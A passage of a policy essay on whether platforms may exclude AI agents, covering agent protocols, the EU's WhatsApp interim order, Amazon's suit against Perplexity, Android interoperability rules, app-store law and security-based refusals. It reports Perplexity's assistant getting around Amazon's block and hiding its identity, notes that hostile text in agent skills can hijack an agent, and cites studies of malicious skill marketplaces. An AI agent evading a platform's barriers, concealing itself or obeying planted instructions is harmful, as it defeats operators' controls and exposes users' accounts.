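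Forking a protocol is a realistic option for those who can bring their counterparties with them. Shopify could move thousands of stores to a new version within days, though AI assistants would still need to adopt it. A company that runs both the orchestrator and the agents on its internal network can change the protocol without losing any counterparties. Most others have a stronger incentive to join the larger network. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, four months after A2A appeared. If even IBM chose to join rather than compete, a small group, such as a group of plumbers, has little leverage in threatening to fork.

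Hydari and Muzaffar's argument also still applies if someone forks the protocol. A fork replaces the rules for exchanging messages, but the ranking that lost the plumber his bookings is inside the company's orchestrator, which outsiders cannot copy.

### The French recommendation

In its July 2026 opinion, summarized in English as *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence recommends that companies develop and maintain standards for agentic commerce through transparent, open and collaborative processes (recommendation 6). The aim is to prevent any dominant operator from gaining excessive control or influence. The authority also asks for as much openness as security and reliability permit, including open-source software and full interoperability. It is partly concerned about newcomers, who have to comply with standards they had no part in writing.

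UCP meets part of the recommendation. Its text is open source, anyone can contribute after signing a license agreement, and the Tech Council is supposed to publish its minutes within a week, though it can redact them. Google holds two of the three votes on the Governing Council, which is harder to reconcile with the recommendation if Google counts as dominant in this field. The opinion doesn't decide whether it does. The Tech Council also doesn't represent everyone who has to follow its rules. UCP Checker cites two German trade publications that noticed European and Asian companies were absent after the April expansion. In May the council added a field for advertising data to the core protocol, so that an order can carry the identifier of the ad that led to it. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell advertising, had votes, but most of the merchants whose orders may carry the data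 did not.

An orchestrator could comply fully with the sixth recommendation and still choose which services to call. The authority addresses this choice in its second recommendation, where it calls for particular vigilance under competition law about the criteria agents use to select, rank and recommend services.

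## Whether a platform may shut out an agent its user has chosen

An open protocol is of little use to an agent if the platform refuses to let it in. Suppose the tenant has an account on a booking site for tradespeople and wants another company's assistant to log in and book the plumber there. The site's operator may refuse because it has its own assistant, or because it doesn't trust outside software with customers' accounts. An access duty is a legal obligation to let outsiders use a platform on terms that the operator can't set or withdraw at will. In June 2026 the European Commission imposed such a duty on Meta, at least temporarily. Two months later an American appeals court sided with an AI company against Amazon, but did not give anyone a right of access.

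### Who can claim access, and why

The tenant can claim a right to delegate, under which anyone who may book a plumber by hand should be free to have software do it. Perplexity relied on this idea when Amazon sued it over a shopping agent in November 2025. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor". The right would belong to the user, cover only what the user may already do, and apply equally to small and large sites.

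The assistant's maker has a different claim, based on competition. A company that dominates one market, such as messaging, should not use that position to keep rivals out of another, such as AI assistants. No user has to complain, but someone has to show that the operator is dominant. A booking site with plenty of competitors could probably turn away every assistant without breaking competition law.

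The public may also have an interest in open infrastructure. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues for a general right of access to the data and systems people depend on. In his view, antitrust law corrects only the abuses of monopolies, while companies throughout the industry routinely refuse access. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief in the Amazon case that journalists and researchers study platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools that users voluntarily let into their accounts, so a law against such software would hinder them too.

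These claims can call for different remedies. If the booking site admitted the three largest assistants and nobody else, some competition among assistants would survive. But a tenant who uses a fourth would still have to book by hand, and the change would not help a journalist investigating how the site ranks plumbers.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to other assistants

In May 2022 Meta opened its WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users, to businesses of all sizes. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) dates the arrival of AI assistants on WhatsApp to April 2023 for Luzia, autumn 2024 for Microsoft's Copilot, December 2024 for ChatGPT and April 2025 for Perplexity. From November 2024 Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users' questions.

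On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from January 15, 2026 to those already there. Businesses could still use WhatsApp's interface to serve their own customers, so a plumber could have an agent take bookings there.

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, the same month that Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms. In February, the Commission told Meta that it might issue an urgent order. On March 4, 2026, Meta let the assistants back in but began charging them between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country.

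Meta's fee of a few cents per message adds up quickly for an AI assistant. An assistant that sends a user ten replies a day, or 300 a month, would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for that user, which a free service could hardly afford. A plumber could easily pay the same rates, since six messages about a €150 repair would cost at most 79 cents. In her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee economically unsustainable for Meta's competitors but gave no calculation.

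On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that had applied before October 15, 2025, including free access. The Commission can issue such an order if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It had done so only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, as well as daily penalties.

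### From *Bronner* to *Android Auto*

Competition law normally lets even a dominant company refuse to share its facilities. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about a newspaper publisher that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, the EU's Court of Justice set strict conditions for requiring a company to share. One is that the facility must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The Commission would have struggled to show this for WhatsApp, because assistants also reach people through their own apps and websites, and most of ChatGPT's users presumably found it without WhatsApp.

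The court has exempted several situations from these conditions. Schrepel lists cases where a company grants access but on unfair terms, and cases where public money paid for the infrastructure and the company doesn't own it. *Android Auto* (February 2025) concerned Google's refusal to support an Italian car-charging app on its dashboard system. In that case the court also exempted infrastructure that a company developed for third parties to use, so such infrastructure need not be indispensable. If the company had already let others in, the court treated that as evidence of what the infrastructure was built for.

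The Commission took this approach with WhatsApp. It found that Meta had developed the interface for third parties and kept it open to them from at least May 2022 until the ban. The Commission could therefore ask whether Meta's conduct departed from competition on the merits and could exclude rivals, without having to prove that WhatsApp was indispensable to assistants. Schrepel reviewed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*. In older cases where a dominant company cut off an existing customer, the earlier supply was one consideration under the refusal-to-supply rules. In the WhatsApp case, the earlier supply was the reason those rules didn't apply.

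American courts have also given weight to past dealings, but more cautiously. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court said that case was at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

A test based on past access gives more protection to an operator that never opened its platform than to one that opened it and later closed it. Dominant companies usually object that a duty to share weakens their incentive to invest. The Commission answered that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access, so it could no longer make this argument. That answer is convincing for WhatsApp, but less so for platforms that nobody has built yet. A company planning an agent marketplace may now expect that it couldn't shut outsiders out later, and may exclude them from the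 start. It is hard to guess how many companies would do this, since a marketplace without outsiders isn't worth much.

### The dispute over a price of zero

The price the Commission set, zero, is more unusual than the test it applied. Schrepel compared 108 Commission decisions and EU court judgments on access, covering 73 cases since 1974. He concludes that no earlier Commission order under Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position, had set the price at zero. Meta objects that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies now get for free a product that many European companies pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

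Ribera replied that the order only makes Meta go back to what it had been doing voluntarily. This is a good argument for a temporary price of zero, because the Commission can act without first working out what an assistant's messages cost WhatsApp, and Meta had already allowed free replies for almost a year.

The argument is weaker for a permanent price, because traffic from assistants may grow far beyond what Meta expected when it set the old terms, and handling that traffic costs money. But a fee can exclude rivals while looking neutral. If Meta charged its own assistant the same amount per message, the money would stay inside the company, whereas OpenAI or Luzia would lose it. A fee based on WhatsApp's costs would be easier to defend than one that only Meta can afford. The Commission has not said what fee would be lawful on WhatsApp, although two decisions it made in July 2026 under the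 Digital Markets Act do price access to Google's services.

The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. All these findings are provisional. The main investigation continues without a deadline, and the interim order ends with the final decision or in June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said in June that it would appeal.

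### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon, unlike Meta, had never invited outside assistants onto its platform. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Amazon's account, reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

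In a letter to Perplexity on October 31, Amazon (2025) objected to this concealment and to the broad rights Perplexity claimed to collect passwords and payment details. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery.

Amazon sued Perplexity a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling extended a principle from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*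 to AI agents. Under that principle, a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if users consent to that access. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The judges concluded that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

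This answer depended on how Comet works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, then communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. As McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the assistant itself can't access anything under the statute.

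The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract because it consisted mostly of claims that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

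The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the outcome legally and technically right. The ruling is probably correct as a reading of an anti-hacking law, but it protects delegation only incidentally, because it depends on which computer contacts Amazon. If Perplexity ran the same assistant on its own servers, with the same customer's permission, a court might find that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's site. Developers therefore have a legal reason to route requests through users' computers, whether or not that makes the agents safer.

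### What Amazon can still do

The ruling left Amazon with other options. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court also left open whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeal under the CFAA over its scraping of public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray report that hiQ ended up under a permanent injunction and owing $500,000 in damages.

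Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 20, ten days after the court refused to rehear the case, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a popup telling customers that an unauthorized agent's access violated conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which also relies on contract and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Meta had been on the other side of such a dispute in June, when it had to readmit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp.

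Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block. Its spokesperson also compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits an app that advertises a restaurant's meals and takes orders in its own name, but it fits less well when the customer already has an account with the shop and sends someone to place an order. Perplexity's comparison with hired help is closer, although a shop can see a human helper walk in, whereas Comet did not identify itself.

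A shop that enforces its contract may end up suing its own customers. Amazon's customers are the people who agreed to its conditions, so the simplest person to sue is someone who was trying to buy something. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites rely more on contractual barriers, people may incur legal liability without realizing it, because they would have to check what each site permits.

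A platform can block an agent technically without suing. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve Comet, so Perplexity can't use it to make Amazon remove an effective barrier. Lin and colleagues, who consider screen-reading agents hard to detect, predict that large platforms may resort to subtler methods, such as displaying elements that make an agent click around pointlessly or draw it toward a promoted product. They don't report any platform doing this. Such interference would be worse for users than an open refusal, because a tenant whose assistant keeps failing will probably blame the assistant, while one who sees a popup blocking it knows to try another site.

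In Europe, a company such as Perplexity could try competition law instead, but it would first have to show that Amazon is dominant. Amazon could then argue that *Bronner* applies because it built its store for shoppers and sellers, not for other companies' assistants. The exception that helped ChatGPT return to WhatsApp might therefore not cover Perplexity's Comet.

### Certification as a limit on refusal

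An agent that identifies itself currently risks losing access, because the site can then block it. A certificate could change this if sites had to admit the agents that hold one. Zhang and Xu propose such an arrangement in their model of agents that work inside users' accounts.

They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The user can revoke it at any time. The agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new account holder, and can do only what the user may do. The right covers only how somebody uses an account, whether by hand or through software. It doesn't give the agent's developer a separate right to access the platform, so it would not have helped ChatGPT on WhatsApp, where the assistant operated as a business that users messaged.

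Zhang and Xu compare three ways of allocating control. Platform control lets the site refuse any agent, while user control lets the user send any agent. Certified delegation requires the site to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard for matters such as authorization, security, data use and request volume, but lets it refuse others.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose delegated booking creates a value of 12 for the tenant, the agent's developer and the site together. The developer must first spend 4.5 on adapting the agent to the site. The three then divide the 12 according to the Shapley value, the rule Zhang and Xu use. It gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join.

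If the site can refuse the agent, the tenant, the developer and the site must all agree before any value is created, so each receives 4. The developer would lose 0.5, so it never builds the agent. If the tenant has a right to send the agent, the tenant and the developer can create the whole value without the site's consent and receive 6 each, which gives the developer a profit of 1.5.

Now suppose a careless agent causes harm of 3 to the site and its other customers, and the developer could prevent this by spending 1. Under user control, the developer has no reason to do so, because others bear the harm, and the total gain is 12 − 4.5 − 3 = 4.5. If certification requires the precaution, the developer still earns 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, and the total gain rises to 6.5. But if compliance cost 2 instead of 1, the developer would lose money and stay away, and the tenant would be no better off than under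 the site's veto.

Whoever writes the standard therefore has much of the power that the site gives up. If the site wrote the standard, it could require tests that only its own assistant passes easily. If agent developers wrote it, they might leave out precautions that protect other people.

The results also depend on the model's assumptions that the parties can't agree in advance on how much each will invest, that they divide the gains according to a formula, and that an inspector can verify whether an agent meets the standard. Real companies may bargain harder than the formula implies, and an agent may behave differently after an update. Zhang and Xu present their simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of actual disputes, and don't claim that one arrangement is always best. Users' control is more valuable where most of the benefit comes from a capable agent and a user who has set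 it up well, while the platform's control is more valuable where mistakes would expose other people, as they might in a social network full of private messages. By that logic, the tenant has a stronger case for sending an agent to a booking site than to a workplace chat service like Slack.

Comet might have failed the test. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that get around security systems or can't be audited, and Amazon accuses Perplexity of evading both its barrier and its attempts to identify the agent. In Perplexity's defense, it could not have obtained a certificate that bound Amazon, so identifying its agent would only have led Amazon to block it.

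### Whose side the new agent is on

A safe agent that acts with the user's permission may still serve someone else's interests. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect most agents to be "platform agents", go-betweens that serve the company controlling them. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which are controlled by the user and have no competing obligations to a platform. An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see what it does and what data it collects.

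With an advocate on each side, the tenant and the plumber could negotiate without a booking site that earns money from both. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the two would still need some service to find each other, but they expect an advocate to be better than a person at noticing when such a service takes advantage of its users and at switching to another.

They don't expect companies to build advocates unprompted, because the companies with the most users, data and money have more to gain from platform agents. They therefore call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and rules against shutting out competitors. A duty to admit users' agents would serve this last purpose, because an advocate can do little for its user if no site admits it.

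Lin and colleagues describe a less hopeful outcome. An agent that collects, filters and reorders offers from several sites takes over the sites' former role. Sellers who once paid for a place at the top of a site's list would then have reason to pay the agent's maker instead. Muse illustrates the problem because users choose it, but Meta, which depends on advertising revenue, runs it.

An access duty based on the user's permission would admit Muse as readily as an advocate, even if Kapoor and colleagues answered that Muse is the kind of platform agent they oppose, because the user has given both the same permission. Control over the software doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. A tenant may run an agent at home on a model that somebody else trained, and training can tilt a model toward particular tools, as the *BiasBusters* experiment found.

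An agent's own steering can add to the site's. Suppose the booking site's ranking costs the tenant an average of €12 per repair compared with an unbiased one, and an outside assistant's bias costs €8. If the assistant searches the whole market, the tenant saves €4 by using it. If it only picks from the first few plumbers on the site's list, the tenant may lose up to €20 from the two biases combined. Access to one site is therefore worth much more to the tenant if the assistant can also search others.

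The risk that an agent will steer its users is still a poor reason to let a platform shut it out. Amazon earns money from what its customers see and has its own shopping agent, so it is not a disinterested judge of whether Muse serves them well. If sites had to admit every certified agent, a tenant who distrusted one could quickly switch to another. That would restrain the agents' makers somewhat, but only if tenants found out that an agent was steering them.

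## App-store rules, and security as a ground for exclusion

Security was one of Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse, and Slack cited it when restricting access to workplace messages. Apple and Google have long used security to defend their control of app stores, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much of that defense to accept. App stores are also the closest existing parallel to agent marketplaces, because one company sets the terms on which outside developers list their software.

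### Five powers of an app store

An app store operator reviews apps before listing them, charges commission, limits what developers may tell customers about cheaper ways to pay, decides which phone functions apps can use, and removes apps it no longer wants. The law treats these powers separately, so an operator may be free to reject an app but not to charge its developer a particular fee.

The DMA deals with all of them to some extent. Gatekeepers must let users install apps and app stores from elsewhere (Article 6(4)), and must admit developers to their own stores on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions, with a published way to settle disputes (Article 6(12)). Article 5(4) lets developers tell customers about offers outside the store, and Article 6(7) gives outsiders free access to the operating system functions that the gatekeeper's own services use. These duties apply without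 proof of harm to competition. Bruegel contrasts this with antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce remedies.

### Paying outside the store

Lawyers call it "steering" when a developer directs customers to an outside payment page. Elsewhere in the debate about agents, the word usually refers to steering by the operator. The American dispute over links to these pages shows how a fee can undo a right of access.

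In 2021 a federal court in California, in a case brought by the game company Epic, ordered Apple to let developers add links and buttons for outside payment, but the order didn't mention commissions. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of tapping one, or 12 percent for small developers. Apple's standard commission inside the store was 30 percent. On a $100 purchase, a developer saved $3 by using a link, but then had to pay a card processor.

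Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt on April 30, 2025 and barred any commission on these purchases. In December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but decided that a permanent ban on commissions went too far. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that Apple may recover the costs genuinely and reasonably necessary to coordinate the links. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) adds that the court also allowed some compensation for intellectual property directly used in such purchases.

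Apple then went to the Supreme Court. The docket, US Supreme Court's *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), shows that the justices agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear one question: whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text never mentioned the conduct. Argument is scheduled for January 11, 2027. Meanwhile, the lower court is setting a fee. In August Apple proposed 15 percent for standard apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and partner programs, and 5 percent for small developers, while Epic says Apple's own figures support a fee of zero. Apple charges nothing for now. If Apple wins at the Supreme Court, it will still have to allow the links but will have more room to charge for them.

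The European Commission fined Google €430 million on July 23, 2026 over its rules for Google Play. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google may charge for helping a developer win a new customer through the store, but its fees were too high and it charged them for too long. Google had 60 days to comply. In April 2025, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million for similar restrictions. Android Authority (2026) reports that Google objected that the EU's rules create a loophole around app review and could expose users to more risk. Google's reviewers can check an app but not everything on the website it links to. That is a reason to warn users about dangerous sites, but it doesn't explain why developers should pay a large commission on purchases made on safe ones.

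Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect on December 18, 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores and outside payment. The Act accepts security, privacy and the protection of young people as possible justifications for restrictions. Apple now charges a standard 15 percent commission in Japan on purchases made through links from an App Store app.

The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company (AiSeek, *UK Competition Regulator Designates Apple With Strategic Market Status*, 2026). Apple made commitments on app review and interoperability in April 2026. On June 30, the CMA proposed letting developers steer customers to outside payment, with fees below the current commissions (Stanciuc, *UK regulator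 proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*, 2026). *UK CMA Proposals for External Payments and NFC* (Tsai, 2026) collects commentary adding that Apple could not use scare tactics on customers who leave, or charge for services the developer doesn't use. Apple called the plan "highly intrusive" and a form of price regulation (iClarified, *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation*, 2026). By November 6, the CMA had published the responses to its consultation (Wraight, *CMA names new subcommittee member on Google mobile case after steering consultation*, 2026).

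All four jurisdictions found that a duty to allow something needs a rule on what can be charged for it, as did the Commission with WhatsApp. But a right to link out would help a supplier less on an agent platform than in an app store. An app's developer designs the screen, so a payment button stays where the developer puts it. A plumber's agent sends its offer to the tenant's assistant, which may summarize it and leave out the discount for booking directly. To benefit from the right, the plumber would also need a rule requiring the assistant to pass the offer on.

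### What agent stores reserve for themselves

Agent stores have copied much of the app stores' contract. Slack, for example, reviews apps and limits data use. OpenAI's guidelines for apps inside ChatGPT, published when it opened submissions in December 2025, require a privacy policy and accurate descriptions of what each tool does. They also forbid text that manipulates how the model chooses or uses other developers' apps. Phone app stores, where people read the descriptions, have no close equivalent to this rule. The rule addresses a weakness of models that choose tools based on the wording of their descriptions.

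The same guidelines let OpenAI reject or remove an app at any time, for any reason and without notice. An operator needs some freedom to act quickly against a dangerous app, but this clause would also let OpenAI exclude a safe app that competes with something OpenAI is about to launch.

Store rules also matter less for agents because app-store law mostly governs whether an app is admitted and whether it can stay. Once people have installed a phone app, they can open it without going back through the store. An orchestrator, however, selects an agent anew for every request, so a plumber's agent can pass the review, stay listed for years and never receive a job.

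### Android opens to other assistants

The DMA's interoperability rule governs more of how agents work. On July 16, 2026 the Commission specified how Google must apply it to AI assistants on Android, which around 60 percent of European mobile users have. Google's Gemini could already be started by voice, read what was on the screen and act inside other apps, while assistants that users installed themselves mostly could not.

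The number of features the decision covers depends on how one counts. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11:

| Purpose | Features |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press of the home button; always-on detection of a spoken wake word |
| Understanding the situation | Central access to apps' data on the device; context-aware intelligence; live input from sensors such as the microphone, camera and screen |
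| Acting | Structured integration with apps; screen automation; control of system settings |
| Computing | Access to models already on the device; installing the assistant's own models; running in the background |

The Commission's final list has 11 items. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, counts 12 because it lists integration with Google's own services separately, while the Commission puts access to Gmail, Maps and other Google apps under structured integration. The April draft had a thirteenth item, proactive suggestions, which the final list includes under context-aware intelligence.

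Two of the features would help the tenant with the leaking tap. With structured integration, the maker of a booking app could offer "schedule a repair" as a task that any assistant may call. With screen automation, the assistant could open the booking app in a separate virtual window and fill in the form as a person would, so even a plumber whose app has no connection for agents could get the job. The Commission describes structured integration as requiring consent from both the app and the user, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. However, the decision binds Google, not app makers, so it would not by itself stop a shop like Amazon from blocking an assistant inside its own app.

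Google must provide access free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and give rivals any new function of these features when its own services get it. It must comply by the release of Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027. Google has another year, until Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is binding and that courts can review it, but that it carries no fine because this kind of procedure doesn't assess whether Google broke the law.

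Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use five features: central access to apps' data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and control of system settings. Google has to publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1, when it must also begin accepting applications. Each assessment may take four weeks, so an assistant that applies on the first day and passes at the first attempt could have its certificate two months before the August deadline.

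The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. But according to Wolters Kluwer, Google writes the detailed criteria, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. The five features include most of what makes an assistant useful. A rival without a certificate could answer to its name and hear the user's request, but it couldn't use these features to carry it out.

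### The case for strict control

The damage a bad agent can do is easy to underestimate, and it is a reason for the certificate even if a suspicious regulator might see a concession to Google's lobbying. A fraudulent flashlight app exposes whatever the phone lets it access, but an agent may already have access to its user's mail, files and payment details. A few lines of hostile text can be enough to turn that access against the user, possibly while the user is asleep.

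Apple (2026) made a version of this case in its response to the Commission's draft measures for Android, saying they would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". It cited accidental microphone recordings, the amount of data outside assistants could read, and the actions they could take in apps and in the system. Apple has an interest here because the same article of the DMA applies to the iPhone, but the risks can still be real. For example, a microphone that listens for five companies' wake words can go wrong in more ways than one that listens for a single company's.

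In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish skills for the OpenClaw agent, and identified 341 (12 percent) as malicious. A skill is a package of instructions, often with program code, that an agent loads to carry out a type of task. Nearly all of the malicious skills belonged to a single campaign, which told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really a program for stealing passwords. A large number of malicious skills in an open marketplace may therefore come from one attacker, and a fairly simple check might have removed most of those on ClawHub.

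*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a broader study, used an automated scanner to check 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent and patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2 percent. The first figure mostly reflects carelessness, such as asking for more access than the task needs. The scanner's precision was 86.7 percent, so roughly one warning in eight was false. An operator that automatically removed every skill such a scanner flagged would remove hundreds of harmless ones. Both studies count listings rather than installations, so neither shows how likely an ordinary user was to load a bad skill.

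Even so, an operator that lets anyone publish without any checks leaves its users to find the malicious skills themselves. Most of them can't read program code, and an agent that picks its own tools may not ask them. Central review also takes less work, because the operator can examine a skill once instead of having thousands of users examine it separately. This is the best argument for giving operators strong powers to refuse and remove skills.

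### Whether an operator owes a duty of care

A user harmed by an agent may want more than the agent's removal if the operator could easily have stopped it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, consider how courts could assign responsibility when nobody intended the harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say the system acted on its own.

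Mukherjee and Chang answer that the design of the system is evidence of human fault. Its objectives show what its makers wanted, its risk warnings show what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards show how much care they took. For the last of these they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

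B < P × L

They apply it to developers and others who deploy AI systems, and give filters, human oversight and limits on creating further agents as examples of precautions. The reasoning extends to an operator that lets unknown agents meet, exchange messages and hire one another without moderation, if the operator could have foreseen the harm.

Suppose a marketplace can scan a new skill for €30. If one skill in a hundred steals data and causes €10,000 of damage, the expected loss is €100 per skill. A scan that catches half of the bad skills prevents €50 of that loss, so the operator should pay for it. If a manual review costs another €80 and catches half of the remaining bad skills, it prevents only €25 of loss, so the operator does not have to do it under the formula. An operator that has taken every precaution that prevents more loss than it costs has met its duty, and may still list a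 harmful skill without being at fault.

Doing what other marketplaces do isn't necessarily enough. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting available safety devices. An operator that doesn't scan skills could hardly defend itself by saying that its competitors don't either.

But a duty of care also gives operators a reason to exclude too much. An operator that admits a dangerous agent may have to pay damages, whereas the loss from refusing a safe one falls on the developer and its would-be customers. An operator with a competing agent may profit from the refusal. The heavier the liability, the more an operator will prefer to refuse in doubtful cases. A legal system that makes operators responsible for the agents they admit therefore also needs some way to review their refusals.

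### Telling a security reason from a pretext

An operator can cite security as a genuine reason for a refusal or as an excuse, and its motives are hard to prove, so it is more practical to examine how it made the decision. An exclusion on security grounds should meet five conditions.

1. The operator has stated the criterion in advance, in terms a developer can act on. "Must ask the user before sending money" qualifies, and "must be trustworthy" does not.
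2. The operator has evidence that this agent, or this type of agent, fails the criterion. In an emergency it may suspend the agent first and produce the evidence within days.
3. The operator's own agents have to meet the same criterion.
4. No milder measure would do. The operator could warn users, require confirmation for risky actions or withhold a single permission before it removes the agent altogether.
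5. The developer can appeal to somebody the operator doesn't control.

The third condition is the hardest to get around and probably the most informative. An operator that considers screen-reading too dangerous for every agent, including its own, gives up a feature itself, which makes its concern more believable. Operators can see their own agent's code and control its updates, which may justify examining it more quickly but not holding it to a lower standard. In its 2025 decision on Apple's devices, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper can't justify restrictions merely because outsiders "are not the gatekeeper, and therefore cannot be trusted".

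Until the new rules apply, Android reserves screen automation, a function called Computer Control, for Google's own services such as Gemini. The risk is serious, since software that can tap through any app can also tap through a banking app. But the exclusion fails the first condition because it depends on who owns the assistant, so a rival can't gain access by improving its security. General evidence that screen automation is dangerous doesn't satisfy the second, because it applies to Gemini as well. The exclusion plainly fails the third. It fails the fourth too, since Google could ask for the user's consent and inspect assistants individually, as it will have to from 2027. Rivals also have no individual decision to appeal. Google may well worry about security, but that doesn't justify this exclusion.

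The certification program does better, though not on every point. Google has to publish its criteria, and the Commission requires them to be objective and non-discriminatory and forbids commercial conditions. But according to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and a developer can't tell from this wording how much hardening is enough. The reasoning requirement also has little to do with security, since a simple assistant that only sets alarms may be safer than one that reasons well.

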